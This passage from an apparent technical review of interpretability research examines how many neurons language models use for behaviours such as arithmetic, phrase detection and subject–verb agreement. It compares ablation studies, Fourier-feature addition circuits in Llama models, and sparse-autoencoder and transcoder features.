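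Gurnee and colleagues studied how neurons in early layers respond to 21 word pairs whose meaning differs from that of the separate words, such as "social security". For each pair, they found many neurons that responded to the two words together and hardly at all to either word in other combinations. On a larger body of text, the same neurons also responded to a great many unrelated phrases, so they were not dedicated to the pairs.

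Three of these neurons in one layer could identify "social security" almost perfectly when their activations were added up. Suppose, for example, that each has activation 2 on "social security" and activation 3 on some other phrase that leaves the other two inactive. Each neuron alone responds more strongly to the wrong phrase, but the sum is 6 for "social security" and only 3 for each of the other phrases.

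A neuron count would be too high for this one pair and could be far too low for all the phrases together, as with the 14 neurons that computed 28 ANDs. Gurnee and colleagues also found weights consistent with phrases sharing neurons. Neurons in about the first quarter of the layers had unusually large input weights and strongly negative biases, as a simplified model of phrase detection in superposition predicts.

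Middle layers contained neurons that looked much more specialised. One responded to French text, and another to the word "return" in Go code but not in other programming languages. Setting such a neuron to zero raised the model's loss mostly on the kind of text it responded to. Setting one French neuron to zero raised the loss on French text by an average of 8 per cent in the smallest model, which had about 12,000 neurons, but by only 0.2 per cent in the largest, which had about 524,000. A neuron can therefore identify French almost perfectly and still be a small part of what the model uses to process French.

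The smallest successful $k$ is not the number of neurons in a mechanism, because one neuron may be enough to detect a feature even when the model uses many others that carry the same information. The smallest $k$ can also be too high. If one neuron can't identify athletes but five can, the feature may be in superposition, or the model may have a separate neuron for each of five sports. Checking whether several of the neurons are active for the same athlete can distinguish these cases. The check fails for combined features such as "living female footballer", which could activate three neurons that each represent one property.

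Larger models used fewer neurons per feature on average, but the number changed little for word pairs and parts of speech. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that larger models can also divide a broad feature among more specific neurons. For example, a small model might have one neuron for words in capitals, while a larger one has separate neurons for abbreviations, constants in code and shouting. The number of neurons for the broad feature would then rise with model size because the model makes finer distinctions, not because it shares neurons more.

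### Neurons that recur across training runs

If neurons were natural units, separate training runs should produce many of the same ones. Olah and colleagues found curve detectors in four image classifiers with different architectures, and in networks trained to recognise scenes instead of objects. They call this evidence anecdotal, and it concerns simple features from early layers.

In 2024, Gurnee and other colleagues tested the idea in GPT-2 models trained from five random seeds. They correlated the activations of every pair of neurons across the models on 100 million tokens of text. Only 1 to 5 per cent of neurons were universal, meaning they had close counterparts in the other models. Most of the universal neurons had clear interpretations.

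At that rate, between two and ten neurons in a circuit of 200 typical ones would have counterparts in another training run. A list of neurons from one model is therefore unlikely to apply to a model trained from another seed. Each mechanism could still contain a similar number of neurons in both models if they learn the same features but divide them among neurons differently.

### Automated descriptions

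Language models have too many neurons for anyone to inspect by hand. In 2023, Bills and colleagues at OpenAI had one language model describe the neurons of another, and scored the descriptions much as Cunningham and colleagues did. In 2024, Choi and colleagues at Transluce scaled up automatic neuron descriptions. *A Multimodal Automated Interpretability Agent* (2024) presents a more active method for vision models, in which an AI agent writes programs to run experiments on a neuron and revises its hypothesis after each result.

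Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *NeuronScope*, object that most such methods write one description per neuron, as if every neuron had one dominant meaning. The usual score can hide the problem. Suppose that a neuron has $K$ unrelated meanings, that each occurs in a small fraction $p$ of the text and that all cause equal activation. A description that captures one of them perfectly and ignores the others then has the correlation

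$$\rho = \sqrt{\frac{1-Kp}{K(1-p)}} \approx \frac{1}{\sqrt K}$$

with the neuron's activations. For two meanings this is about 0.71, which looks like a good score although the description misses half of the neuron's activations. For five meanings it is about 0.45.

NeuronScope allows several descriptions per neuron. One language model drafts a broad description from the texts that activate the neuron most, and another breaks it into separate conditions. A clustering step groups similar conditions, and each group counts as one meaning. The method then rewrites each group's description several times, using the description's score on other text as feedback. Rewriting raised the scores by roughly 0.05 to 0.1. The final scores averaged 0.39 to 0.52 for neurons in Llama 3.1 8B, depending on the layer, so even separate descriptions left most of the variation in activation unexplained.

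### Strong activations and convenient datasets

Gurnee and colleagues found a neuron in the second layer of the smallest Pythia model whose strongest activations are especially misleading. Of its top 20 examples from ten billion tokens of text, 16 contained the same fragment of German words beginning with "Schönhe". Someone who saw only these examples would conclude that the neuron detects a piece of German spelling, but it also responds to many unrelated phrases, including "prime factors".

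Weaker activations can matter more in total because they are much more common. Suppose a neuron has activation 20 on one token in 1,000 and activation 1 on one token in ten. The strong activations add 0.02 to its average activation and the weak ones add 0.1. The weak ones therefore account for 83 per cent of the total, but none of them would appear in a list of the top 20 examples.

Cammarata and colleagues made this calculation for the curve neuron 3b:379, which is active in 11 per cent of cases, usually weakly. Images that the human labeller had classed as curves or imperfect curves contributed 55 per cent of its average activation. They attribute the remaining 45 per cent to noise and labelling errors rather than a second function, because many of the other images turned out to contain faint curves when they traced which parts had caused the activation. That explanation is plausible for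 this neuron, but few neurons have been checked so carefully. Goh, Olah and colleagues (2021) note in *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* that a CLIP neuron's behaviour sometimes changes distinctly between medium and strong activations.

The choice of text or images can also make a neuron's behavior look simpler than it is. Bolukbasi and colleagues called this an interpretability illusion. One example is the BERT coordinate whose pattern changed between Quora and Wikipedia.

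A probing dataset can create the same illusion if it contains a feature far more often than ordinary text does. Suppose that a neuron activates on every token in a paper's title and on 1 per cent of other tokens. In a test set with equal numbers of both, its precision is 99 per cent. In ordinary text, perhaps one token in 1,000 belongs to a title. Out of 100,000 tokens, the neuron would then activate on 100 title tokens and 999 others, so its precision would fall to 9 per cent. Gurnee and colleagues found a real case in a neuron with an $F_1$ score above 0.95 for titles of scientific papers. These titles accounted for less than half of its activations, and most of the rest came from section titles, so the neuron may well have a single meaning that is broader than the probe suggested.

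### How common polysemantic neurons are

Recent estimates differ widely because researchers count different things. Liu and colleagues report the average number of meanings NeuronScope found per neuron in four layers of each of three models. Layer numbers are in brackets.

| Model | Earliest layer tested | Second layer tested | Third layer tested | Latest layer tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 5.05 (5) | 5.53 (10) | 4.70 (20) | 4.48 (31) |
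| Gemma 2 2B | 2.48 (5) | 2.49 (9) | 2.22 (18) | 2.32 (25) |
| Qwen3 4B | 2.29 (5) | 2.37 (9) | 2.26 (18) | 2.42 (25) |

In Llama, the average number of meanings per neuron peaks at layer 10 and then declines, while the other two models show almost no trend. Llama's averages are about twice as high as the others, but this is weak evidence that larger models have more polysemantic neurons. The three models come from different developers, and the four-billion-parameter model has about as many meanings per neuron as the two-billion-parameter one. The averages also depend on how finely the language model divides a description and how readily the clustering step merges the parts. NeuronScope starts from the strongest activations, so it can miss meanings that appear only in weaker ones.

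*Signal in the Noise* (2025) reports a much lower share of polysemantic neurons, less than 5 per cent in every layer of Pythia-70M and GPT-2 small. But it counts only neurons with strong connections to groups of features from a sparse autoencoder, and considers just the three best-aligned neurons for each group. A neuron with many weak connections would not be counted, so the figure is better read as the share of clearly polysemantic neurons.

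A looser definition gives a higher figure. *Neurons Speak in Ranges* treats a neuron in GPT-2 as polysemantic if it is among the most active 30 per cent for more than one class of text. The sets for positive and negative film reviews overlapped by more than 60 per cent, whereas random sets of the same size would overlap by about 30 per cent. But both kinds of review mention actors and plots, so a neuron that responds only to actors' names could be in both sets and have only one meaning.

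Neurons that detect a word with several meanings, such as "bank", can inflate the estimates too. *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* measures this effect in nine models with 110 million to 70 billion parameters, using 407 words with several meanings. It compares MLP activations for four kinds of sentence pair and summarises the result as

$$R_{\text{lex}} = \frac{M_{\text{same word, different meaning}} - M_{\text{different word, same meaning}}}{M_{\text{same word, same meaning}} - M_{\text{different word, different meaning}}} ,$$

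where $M$ is the average similarity of the activations. A positive value means that sharing a word makes activations more alike than sharing a meaning does. The value was positive in every model, including 0.45 in the largest, Llama 2 70B. In GPT-2, it fell from 0.74 to 0.29 with depth, so shared words are likely to distort estimates most in early layers.

This effect doesn't explain most polysemanticity. Correcting for it in GPT-2 reclassified only about 10 per cent of the neurons that a standard score had flagged as polysemantic, although the correction was deliberately conservative. The effect may also begin before the MLPs. The same calculation on the models' initial word vectors gave values between 0.71 and 0.88, and GPT-2's MLP layers don't clearly exceed that range at any depth. Their activations may therefore be similar mainly because the layers receive similar inputs.

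The distinction affects how neurons should be counted. A neuron that detects the word "bank" has one function in a circuit, whatever the word means in a given sentence, so counting it once is correct. A neuron that detects both lipstick and wild boars has two functions, but a circuit may use only one of them. If a typical Llama neuron has about five meanings, a full description of the 257 neurons in the Dallas circuit would contain nearly 1,300 entries. An explanation of how the model answers that one question could be much shorter, since it needs only the meanings that the question activates, but it might not hold for a prompt on another subject.

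## Counting neurons by ablation: number comparison and arithmetic

Knowing what activates a neuron does not show whether a behaviour depends on it. In ablation studies, researchers first find the neurons that a behaviour needs, then interpret them. The resulting counts can vary widely. For arithmetic, three studies of Llama models with eight billion parameters arrived at 3,200, 320 and 28 neurons.

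### The greater-than circuit in GPT-2 small

Early work of this kind counted whole MLPs. Hanna, Liu and Variengien (2023), in *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?*, studied prompts such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17", which GPT-2 small should complete with a number above 32. The model averaged 81.7 per cent on their metric, the total probability of valid end years minus that of invalid ones.

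To find the components responsible, they copied each prompt and changed the ending of the start year to 01. A component that receives the copy raises the probability of any year after 01, which causes more errors. They fed the copy through one path at a time and kept the components for which this lowered the metric most. The circuit contained the last four MLPs and seven attention heads. The heads bring the start year to the final position, and the MLPs make later years more likely. When only the circuit's connections carried the real prompt, the metric was 72.7 per cent, about 89 per cent of the original. When those connections carried the copy and the rest carried the real prompt, the metric was −36.6 per cent, so the model gave invalid years a higher probability than valid ones.

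Each MLP in GPT-2 small has 3,072 neurons, so the four MLPs in this mechanism contain 12,288. *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism*, a post by the interpretability company Goodfire, reports Hanna and colleagues' finding that individual neurons in these MLPs suppress years before the start year and promote years after it, and that several of them together produce the comparison.

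### 3,200 neurons for one operator

Nikankin and colleagues counted neurons for arithmetic, mainly in Llama 3 8B. Each prompt has four tokens, such as "226 − 68 =", and uses addition, subtraction, multiplication or integer division. They kept only prompts that the model answers correctly, and for each operator they used 100 to find the circuit and 100 to test it.

For each prompt, they picked a random second prompt, such as "21 + 17 =", and overwrote one component's activation with its value on that prompt. They scored the effect as

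$$E = \frac12\left[\frac{P^*(r') - P(r')}{P(r')} + \frac{P(r) - P^*(r)}{P^*(r)}\right],$$

where $r$ is the correct answer (158), $r'$ is the answer to the second prompt (38), and $P$ and $P^*$ are the probabilities before and after the change. Suppose that the probability of 158 falls from 0.8 to 0.5 and that of 38 rises from 0.001 to 0.002. The two terms are 1 and 0.6, so the score is 0.8. The larger term comes from the doubling of a negligible probability, which seems a poor measure of importance. But the most effective components stayed the same when Nikankin and colleagues used logits instead.

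A linear probe could read the answer accurately only at the final position, and only from layer 16 onwards. Individual neurons in layers 16 to 31 were therefore patched and ranked by their average effect. Keeping the top 200 in each layer, roughly 1.5 per cent, and mean-ablating the rest still gave high faithfulness. This makes 3,200 neurons per operator across the 16 layers.

This number reflects a fixed quota of 200 neurons per layer, regardless of how many each layer needs. In a separate test, about 1 per cent of the first MLP's neurons were enough, so including that MLP would add about 143 neurons. Some of these respond to properties of a single number, such as being greater than 100 or ending in 8.

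Faithfulness is measured as the logit of the correct answer divided by the largest logit, so a circuit can score high and still give the right answer less often than the full model. If the correct token has a logit of 19 and a wrong one has 20, the ratio is 0.95, even though the model answers incorrectly.

### How many neurons the operators share

Nikankin and colleagues treat the four operators as four circuits, because roughly 45 per cent of each operator's important neurons are, in their words, "unique". The evidence is an average overlap of 54 per cent between pairs of operators, but this overlap is the number of shared neurons divided by the number in either set. For two sets of 3,200 neurons with $s$ in common,

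$$\frac{s}{6400 - s} = 0.54 \quad\Rightarrow\quad s \approx 2{,}244 ,$$

which is 70 per cent of each set. So only about 30 per cent of one operator's neurons are missing from another's list, and the share found in none of the other three lists can't be larger than that.

A total for arithmetic as a whole would have to count each shared neuron only once. If every pair of operators overlaps to this extent, the four circuits contain between about 4,200 and 6,100 different neurons. Adding up their sizes would give 12,800.

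### Sorting neurons into heuristics

Nikankin and colleagues argue that the neurons implement simple rules, or heuristics, each of which slightly raises the logits of some plausible answers. From activation patterns they drew up five families of rules. A neuron may respond to a range of numbers, a remainder, a pattern of digits or two equal operands, or, in division, promote a small set of unrelated results. To decide whether a neuron follows a given rule, they used this procedure:

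1. Record the neuron's activation for every pair of operands, usually from 0 to 300.
2. If the rule promotes results directly, multiply each activation by the amount that the neuron's output vector contributes to the logit of the correct answer.
3. List the $k$ prompts to which the rule applies.
4. Take the $k$ prompts with the highest values, and assign the neuron to the rule if at least 60 per cent of them are on the list.

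For example, 4,216 of the 45,451 subtraction prompts with non-negative answers have a result from 150 to 180. A neuron follows this rule if at least 2,530 (60 per cent) of its top 4,216 prompts are among them. If its top prompts were unrelated to the result, about 9 per cent would be.

By this test, 91 per cent of the top 3,200 neurons follow at least one rule. But the threshold is much easier to reach for some rules than for others. About half of all prompts have an even first operand, so a neuron that ignores parity scores about 50 per cent on that rule, and one with a modest preference for even operands passes. Nikankin and colleagues set the threshold at 60 per cent to balance false matches against missed ones, which they estimated by hand.

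The rules also overlap. One neuron in layer 31 most strongly promotes numbers from 250 to 259. A person would probably describe it with one rule, but the procedure assigns it to three: results from 240 to 270, results from 250 to 300, and results with 5 as the tens digit.

Ablation gives better evidence that the heuristics matter. Setting all of one heuristic's neurons to zero lowered accuracy on the prompts it applies to by an average of 29 percentage points, from a baseline of 95 per cent. Accuracy on other prompts usually fell less. In a second experiment, Nikankin and colleagues used a prompt's operands and answer to predict which neurons the model needs for it. Ablating those neurons lowered accuracy much more than ablating the same number from heuristics that don't apply to the prompt. In Pythia-6.9B, ablating 25 of the predicted neurons per layer was enough to bring accuracy close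 to zero.

### Steering the answer with 50 neurons

A large drop in accuracy shows that neurons are necessary, but not that their labels correctly describe what they do. In *Fine-Grained Manipulation of Arithmetic Neurons*, Du, Zheng and colleagues (2025) tried to change the right answer to a specific wrong one, for example to make Llama 3 8B answer 137 instead of 136.

They used the same patching score for addition, but ranked the neurons of layers 16 to 31 together and selected the top 320, an average of 20 per layer. Zeroing these lowered accuracy from 92.0 to 0.3 per cent, while zeroing 320 random neurons had no effect. Random neurons are a weak control because most neurons do little on any given prompt. The result still shows that removing 320 neurons can destroy addition, though preserving it may require keeping far more neurons.

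When Du and colleagues applied the 60 per cent rule to their 320 neurons, only 66 passed. They tested only for single digits of the result, not for ranges, remainders or operands, so this is consistent with the earlier figure of 91 per cent. But a linear classifier predicted each digit of the result from all 320 activations with over 90 per cent accuracy, so much of the information about a digit lies in neurons that fail the test individually.

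Du and colleagues used the classifier's weights to rank neurons for each digit. To change a final 6 into a 7, they zeroed the top 50 neurons for 6 and set the top 50 for 7 to their average activation on sums ending in 7. Across all pairs of digits, this produced the intended last digit 81.4 per cent of the time and the intended tens digit 68.1 per cent of the time. The method also corrected 213 of 388 answers whose last digit was wrong.

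The lists for the ten possible last digits have 500 entries in total but only 320 distinct neurons, so some neurons appear on more than one list. Changing a final 0 into a 1 worked 98.6 per cent of the time, but changing it into a 4 worked only 29.9 per cent of the time. Du and colleagues suggest that the model may represent numbers on a helix, which would place 0 and 4 far apart.

### An addition module with 28 neurons

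Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, studied addition and questions about months, weekdays and hours in Llama 3.1 8B. They found that the model answers "what month is six months after August?" by computing $6 + 8 = 14$ and then converting 14 to February. They traced the addition to the MLP in layer 18.

They located it with distributed alignment search, which uses training to find a small set of directions in the residual stream that carry one piece of information. For example, they copied the part of the stream along the "answer" directions from "three months after January" into "one month after July". If the directions are right, the model should answer April instead of August. Just before the layer-18 MLP, they could swap the two inputs, the month and the number of months, separately. Just after it, swapping the inputs worked much less well, but swapping the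 answer worked in 85 to 98 per cent of test pairs, depending on the task.

They then copied the answer directions from month questions into ordinary addition prompts. In over 60 per cent of cases, the model produced the sum of the month question's two inputs, or that sum plus 100. Sums of 3 and 15 both mean March but led to different numbers, so at this point the model represents the sum and not yet the month.

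### Fourier features

The model represents these sums with Fourier features. For a period $T$, the number $n$ becomes a point on a circle, with coordinates

$$\left(\cos\frac{2\pi n}{T},\ \sin\frac{2\pi n}{T}\right).$$

Numbers that differ by a multiple of $T$ share a point on the circle, so a number's position shows only its remainder after division by $T$. Feucht and colleagues found circles with periods 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100, even for months and weekdays, whose cycles have lengths 12 and 7.

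Numbers can be added by adding their angles on a circle. On the circle of period 5, each step is 72 degrees. The number 18 has remainder 3 and lies at 216 degrees, and 4 lies at 288 degrees. Their sum is 504 degrees, which is the same angle as 144 degrees, or remainder 2, the remainder of 22. This circle gives only the remainder, but several circles with different periods can together identify 22.

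The circle of period 100 could in principle distinguish all numbers below 100 by itself, but neighbouring numbers on it are only 3.6 degrees apart, compared with 180 degrees on the circle of period 2. Goodfire's *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network*, a post about the same research, suggests that the circles with short periods help the model tell close numbers apart.

A gated neuron is well suited to this calculation. With $\alpha$ and $\beta$ as the angles of the two inputs,

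$$\cos(\alpha+\beta) = \cos\alpha\cos\beta - \sin\alpha\sin\beta ,$$
$$\sin(\alpha+\beta) = \sin\alpha\cos\beta + \cos\alpha\sin\beta .$$

Each term in the formulas is a product, and a gated neuron multiplies two readings, one through its gate weights and one through its up weights. For questions about hours, Feucht and colleagues found that 17 of their 28 neurons read mainly one input through the gate weights and mainly the other through the up weights. But for plain addition, all 28 read both inputs through both sets of weights, so the formulas don't describe individual neurons exactly.

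### How Feucht and colleagues chose the 28 neurons

They selected neurons by their output weights instead of their effects. Let the columns of $R$ be perpendicular unit vectors spanning the answer directions for a task. A neuron with output vector $v_i$ has the score

$$\omega_i = \frac{|R^{\top} v_i|}{|v_i|} ,$$

which is 1 if the neuron writes only to the answer directions and 0 if it writes to none of them. For addition there are 16 such directions in a stream of 4,096 dimensions, so a random output vector would score about $\sqrt{16/4096} \approx 0.06$. In layer 18, 28 neurons scored above 0.4, or 0.2 per cent of the layer. The same threshold selected 16 neurons for months, 15 for weekdays and 26 for hours, and all but one of these were among the 28.

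Feucht and colleagues chose the 0.4 threshold by eye from the distribution of scores, and a lower threshold would have raised the count. The score also ignores how active a neuron is. Suppose two neurons have output vectors of length 1. One scores 0.2 and has activation 10, so it writes a vector of length 2 to the answer directions. The other scores 0.5 and has activation 1, so it writes a vector of length 0.5. Only the second neuron is counted, even though it writes the shorter vector.

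They tested the selection of 28 neurons by zeroing the other 14,308 neurons in layer 18, by zeroing the 28, and by flipping the signs of the 28 activations. The table shows accuracy in per cent.

| Task | Intact model | Only the 28 left in layer 18 | The 28 zeroed | The 28 flipped | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition, numbers 1 to 100 | 94.6 | 86.4 | 24.1 | 3.0 | 0.5 |
| Weekdays, 1 to 7 days later | 91.8 | 89.8 | 40.8 | 20.4 | 14.3 |
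| Months, 1 to 12 months later | 81.3 | 77.8 | 36.8 | 14.6 | 8.3 |
| Months, 13 to 24 months later | 64.9 | 70.8 | 23.6 | 16.3 | 8.3 |
| Hours, 1 to 24 hours later | 93.1 | 80.6 | 50.7 | 16.3 | 4.2 |

These results are strong for so few neurons, but in the second column only layer 18 was reduced to 28 neurons. The other 31 layers kept all of theirs, 444,416 in total. The test shows that the 28 neurons provide most of layer 18's contribution to addition, but not that they would be enough without the neurons in the other layers.

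To convert the addition result to a faithfulness score, we would need the accuracy with the whole layer-18 MLP zeroed, which the ablation tables don't include. If that accuracy is no higher than the 24.1 per cent left after zeroing the 28 neurons, faithfulness is between 0.88 and 0.91. Most of the additional errors occurred when both numbers were large, and Feucht and colleagues suspect that their threshold missed some neurons with long periods.

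The third column shows that the model still partly works without the 28 neurons, answering 24 per cent of additions and 51 per cent of hour questions correctly, far above chance. Flipping the neurons' signs does more damage than zeroing them, probably because it gives later layers a wrong sum instead of none. On a circle of period 10, for example, reversing the direction of the total turns a 4 into a 9.

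The 28 neurons also mattered for most of the reworded questions. On one rewording of the weekday question, accuracy was 97.6 per cent with only the 28 left in the layer and 50.0 per cent with the 28 zeroed. But on a question about the time of a flight, the intact model's accuracy was 39.5 per cent. It fell to 20.3 per cent with only the 28 left and to 23.0 per cent with them zeroed, so other neurons in layer 18 were at least as important for that wording.

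### Why one count is 3,200 and the other is 28

The counts of 3,200 and 28 neurons differ by a factor of about 114. The table lists the choices behind them, together with those of Du and colleagues.

| | Nikankin and colleagues | Du and colleagues | Feucht and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Llama 3 8B | Llama 3 8B | Llama 3.1 8B |
| Task | Four operators, counted separately | Addition | Addition, months, weekdays and hours |
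| Numbers | Operands usually up to 300 | Operands and sums up to 999 | Operands up to 100 in addition |
| Layers | 16 to 31 | 16 to 31 | 18 |
| Rule for inclusion | Top 200 patching effects in each layer | Top 320 patching effects overall | Output vector close to the answer directions |
| Main test | Keep them and mean-ablate the rest of these layers | Zero them | Keep or zero them within layer 18 |
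| Neurons | 3,200 | 320 | 28 |
| Neurons per layer | 200 | 20 on average | 28 |

The number of layers accounts for a factor of 16. Within one layer, the counts are 200 neurons and 28, which differ by a factor of about seven.

Much of this remaining difference could come from the tests. Reducing layer 18 to the 28 neurons preserved 91 per cent of the model's accuracy on addition. If reducing each of 16 layers to a similar set also preserved 91 per cent, and the losses multiplied, accuracy would fall to less than a quarter of its original value. The real loss might be smaller because layer 18 is unusually important for addition, but a circuit that covers 16 layers generally needs more neurons per layer to pass the same test.

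The two counts also cover different stages of the task. If Llama 3 8B adds numbers in the same layer as Llama 3.1 8B, 2,600 of the 3,200 neurons come after the addition. Many of them could turn the sum into the right token, as one would expect of a layer-31 neuron that promotes 250 to 259. Feucht and colleagues didn't study how later layers turn 14 into "February", so their count leaves out any neurons that do this.

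The range of numbers also matters. Sums up to 200 need less precision in the hundreds than sums up to 999, and the neurons with period 100 weren't used for the questions about hours, months and weekdays. Finally, the finding about the 28 neurons can't be extended to multiplication or division, which require more than adding angles.

The two counts are therefore compatible. The 3,200 figure is an upper bound on the number of neurons in the path from operands to answer in half the model's layers, while 28 is an estimate for one step in one layer. Comparing the methods directly would require applying both selection rules to the same model, prompts and layers.

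### Neurons, clusters or periods

Even the smaller count can be reduced by grouping the 28 neurons, which Feucht and colleagues sorted into six groups, one for each period. As the sum increases, the neurons in each group activate with that group's period, and they write to the matching circle. The addition step therefore has 28 parts if one counts neurons and six if one counts groups. It could also be counted as a single rule, "add the angles", with a list of six periods.

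The groups are arguably the natural units. In the group for period 5, each of the six neurons adds an arrow to the circle, and only the sum of the arrows points to the correct remainder. Describing one neuron as "active when the hour is a multiple of five and the offset has remainder 1" doesn't explain what the group computes.

The neurons that share a circle are also not necessarily redundant. The two angle formulas contain four different products, so even a layer that could multiply perfectly would need several neurons to apply them directly. As with the curve detectors, the neuron count is then a fair measure of the computation but not of the explanation, since one formula describes the whole group.

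Period 2 is simpler. Two neurons write in opposite directions, one for odd sums and one for even sums. When Feucht and colleagues zeroed both, probability moved from the correct answer to its neighbours, which have the wrong parity, so the two neurons together carry one fact about the answer, whether it is odd or even.

Counting periods also requires judgment. Feucht and colleagues trained probes for every period from 1 to 150. Periods 2, 5, 10 and 20 stood out clearly, but the signal for longer periods was more diffuse. They chose 50 and 100 partly because these suit a base-10 system and earlier work had used them. A stricter reading of the probes would give four periods instead of six. The number of neurons depends on a threshold in the same way, but researchers agree on what one neuron is.

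### A bag of heuristics or a shared module

Nikankin and colleagues conclude that language models do arithmetic with a "bag of heuristics", many simple rules with no single algorithm connecting them. Their ablations support this: removing one rule's neurons mostly harms the prompts that rule applies to, and several other rules still support the right answer. Llama 3 8B also fails on 16 per cent of multiplication problems with small numbers, which a proper algorithm would not do. More rules applied to the prompts it got wrong than to those it got right, but together they gave the correct answer slightly less support.

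However, the rules are compatible with an algorithm. A neuron that responds to a remainder after division by 5 is a separate heuristic in one account and part of an angle calculation in the other. Nikankin and colleagues list a layer-17 neuron that responds when either operand has remainder 2 after division by 5. This neuron alone gives no reason to suspect that other neurons complete a circle with it.

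The strongest evidence for a shared module is that the model uses the same neurons across tasks. Their activations follow the same periodic pattern for hours, months and numbers, including periods of 5 and 10, which calendar arithmetic does not need. Rules memorised separately for each kind of question would be unlikely to produce this. When the model gave the wrong month, as for "twenty months after October", Feucht and colleagues could still recover the correct sum in 63 per cent of attempts. This suggests that the model often adds correctly but fails at a later step.

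Some of the evidence for the module is weaker. Feucht and colleagues had to enlarge the circles to ten times their natural size to change the model's answers through them, and the effect varied a good deal between prompts. For this reason, Goodfire calls the account "compelling, but incomplete". The weekdays fit only after adjustments. Copying sums between tasks worked best with Monday counted as 5, while steering worked best with Saturday counted as 0. The researchers say they don't understand how the model numbers the days.

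A compact module for adding small numbers could well be part of a larger collection of rules that prepare its inputs, turn its sums into tokens and handle the other operators. If so, 28 neurons would be a reasonable size for the addition step in layer 18, and the size of the whole mechanism would depend mostly on how many neurons in later layers one includes.

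## The same behaviour counted in neurons and in learned features

The arithmetic counts differ partly because the studies used different layers, prompts and number ranges. To find out how much the choice of unit matters, researchers have to keep the model and task fixed and change only what they count. Several have done this for subject–verb agreement, comparing neurons with sparse autoencoder (SAE) features.

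Many researchers expected that explaining the same behaviour would take more neurons than learned features. In 2024, Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda wrote that interpretable features are typically combinations of extremely many neurons, which makes neuron-level circuits intractably large.

### Feature circuits in Pythia-70M

Marks and colleagues put numbers on this expectation. They trained a separate SAE for the attention output, the MLP output and the residual stream in each layer of Pythia-70M. Each SAE rewrites a vector $x$ of 512 coordinates as

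$$x = \sum_i f_i(x)\,v_i + b + \epsilon(x) ,$$

where $v_i$ is the direction of feature $i$, $f_i(x)$ is its activation (zero for most features), $b$ is a constant, and $\epsilon(x)$ is the error, the part of $x$ that the SAE fails to reproduce. Each SAE has 64 times as many features as the vector has coordinates, or 32,768.

They treated every feature and every error term as a unit of the model, gave each one an attribution score and kept those above a threshold. They then repeated the procedure with the coordinates of the same vectors in place of features. Fewer than 100 feature units explained most of the model's preference for the right verb, but explaining half of it took around 1,500 coordinates. Destroying the behaviour required ablating only a few feature units, but hundreds of coordinates.

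The SAEs also have far more units to choose from. At one token position, the 18 vectors have 9,216 coordinates but about 590,000 features, so it takes about 13 bits to identify a coordinate and 19 to identify a feature. A list of 100 features therefore takes about 1,900 bits, and a list of 1,500 coordinates about 19,800. The feature list is still shorter, by a factor of about ten when measured in bits instead of 15 when counting units.

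The error terms are a more serious problem for the comparison. Each one counts as a single unit, although it is an uninterpretable vector of 512 numbers. The errors contained 1 to 15 per cent of the variance. Marks and colleagues acknowledge that comparing these terms with neurons is unfair, so they also tested circuits without them. Removing the errors in the residual stream severely disrupted the model, but removing those in the attention and MLP outputs did less damage. Some of a small feature circuit's faithfulness can therefore come from a few large, unexplained units.

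The circuit they examined by hand also covered much less of the behaviour than the averages suggest. For sentences such as "The athlete that the managers like", they used a high threshold to keep the number of units manageable, which left a circuit with 86 units and a faithfulness of 0.21. The circuit is still understandable. Some features detect whether the subject is singular or plural, some detect the start of a phrase or clause that modifies the subject, and others then promote the matching verb form. Crowdworkers also rated features as significantly more interpretable than coordinates.

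However, the 2,048 MLP activations in each layer were not among the candidates, so the result says little about MLP neurons.

### Cross-layer transcoders and thresholded neurons

Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, did compare learned features with MLP neurons. Their features come from a cross-layer transcoder, a network that imitates all of a model's MLPs together. Each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the imitated MLP output of that layer and of every later one:

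$$\hat y^{\,\ell} = \sum_{\ell'=1}^{\ell} W^{\ell' \to \ell}\, a^{\ell'} .$$

Here $a^{\ell'}$ contains the feature activations at layer $\ell'$, and $\hat y^{\,\ell}$ is the imitated output at layer $\ell$. For a small 18-layer model, their largest transcoder had ten million features, of which an average of 88 were active at each token. When it replaced all the MLPs, the model's most likely next token stayed the same on half the test prompts.

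As a baseline, they set every neuron whose activation was below a threshold to zero and treated the remaining neurons as features. They tried a range of thresholds, since a higher threshold leaves fewer neurons but makes them easier to interpret. Cross-layer transcoders did best on every measure, ordinary transcoders trained on one layer at a time came second, and both substantially outperformed the neurons.

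This baseline selects neurons by the size of their activations and ignores their effect on the answer. Suppose one neuron has activation 5 and raises the correct answer's logit by 0.01 per unit of activation, while another has activation 0.5 and raises it by 2 per unit. The first contributes 0.05 and the second 1, but an activation threshold of 1 keeps only the first. Arora and colleagues argue that running the same tracing method on all neurons, without a threshold, would have been a more informative comparison. Ameisen and colleagues themselves write that their method can use MLP neurons and still produce useful insights.

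A cross-layer transcoder can reduce the number of features in a mechanism by merging repeated steps. For the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", ordinary transcoders produced a chain of seven "Copenhagen" features, each activating the next. The cross-layer transcoder replaced the chain with features in the first layer. This is easier to read, but it hides a process that the real model may also use, in which "Copenhagen" and "Denmark" features strengthen each other from layer to layer.

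The size of these feature circuits, like that of neuron circuits, depends on a threshold. For one prompt about an acronym, Ameisen and colleagues reduced the graph of features from 236 nodes to 27 by pruning more heavily, but their score for how much of the computation the graph accounts for fell from 0.87 to 0.58.

### Subject–verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B

Arora and colleagues returned to the agreement task and included MLP activations among the units. They used Llama 3.1 8B and four sentence templates:

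| Template | Prompt | Right verb | Wrong verb |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | The parents | are | is |
| Within a relative clause | The athlete that the managers | like | likes |
| Across a relative clause | The athlete that the managers like | does | do |
| Across a prepositional phrase | The secretaries near the cars | have | has |

The two prompts in each pair differ in whether the noun that controls the verb is singular or plural. Each template has 300 pairs for scoring the units and 40 for testing the circuits. The comparison covers the coordinates of the MLP activations, MLP outputs, attention outputs and residual stream, as well as SAE features for the last three. The SAEs come from Llama Scope, a public collection, and have eight times as many features as the vectors have coordinates.

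They first scored the units with integrated gradients, the method Marks and colleagues had used. Circuits made of MLP activations were about 100 times smaller than equally good circuits made of MLP outputs. The gap was about as large in Google's Gemma 2 2B, and Gemma 2 9B showed the same pattern.

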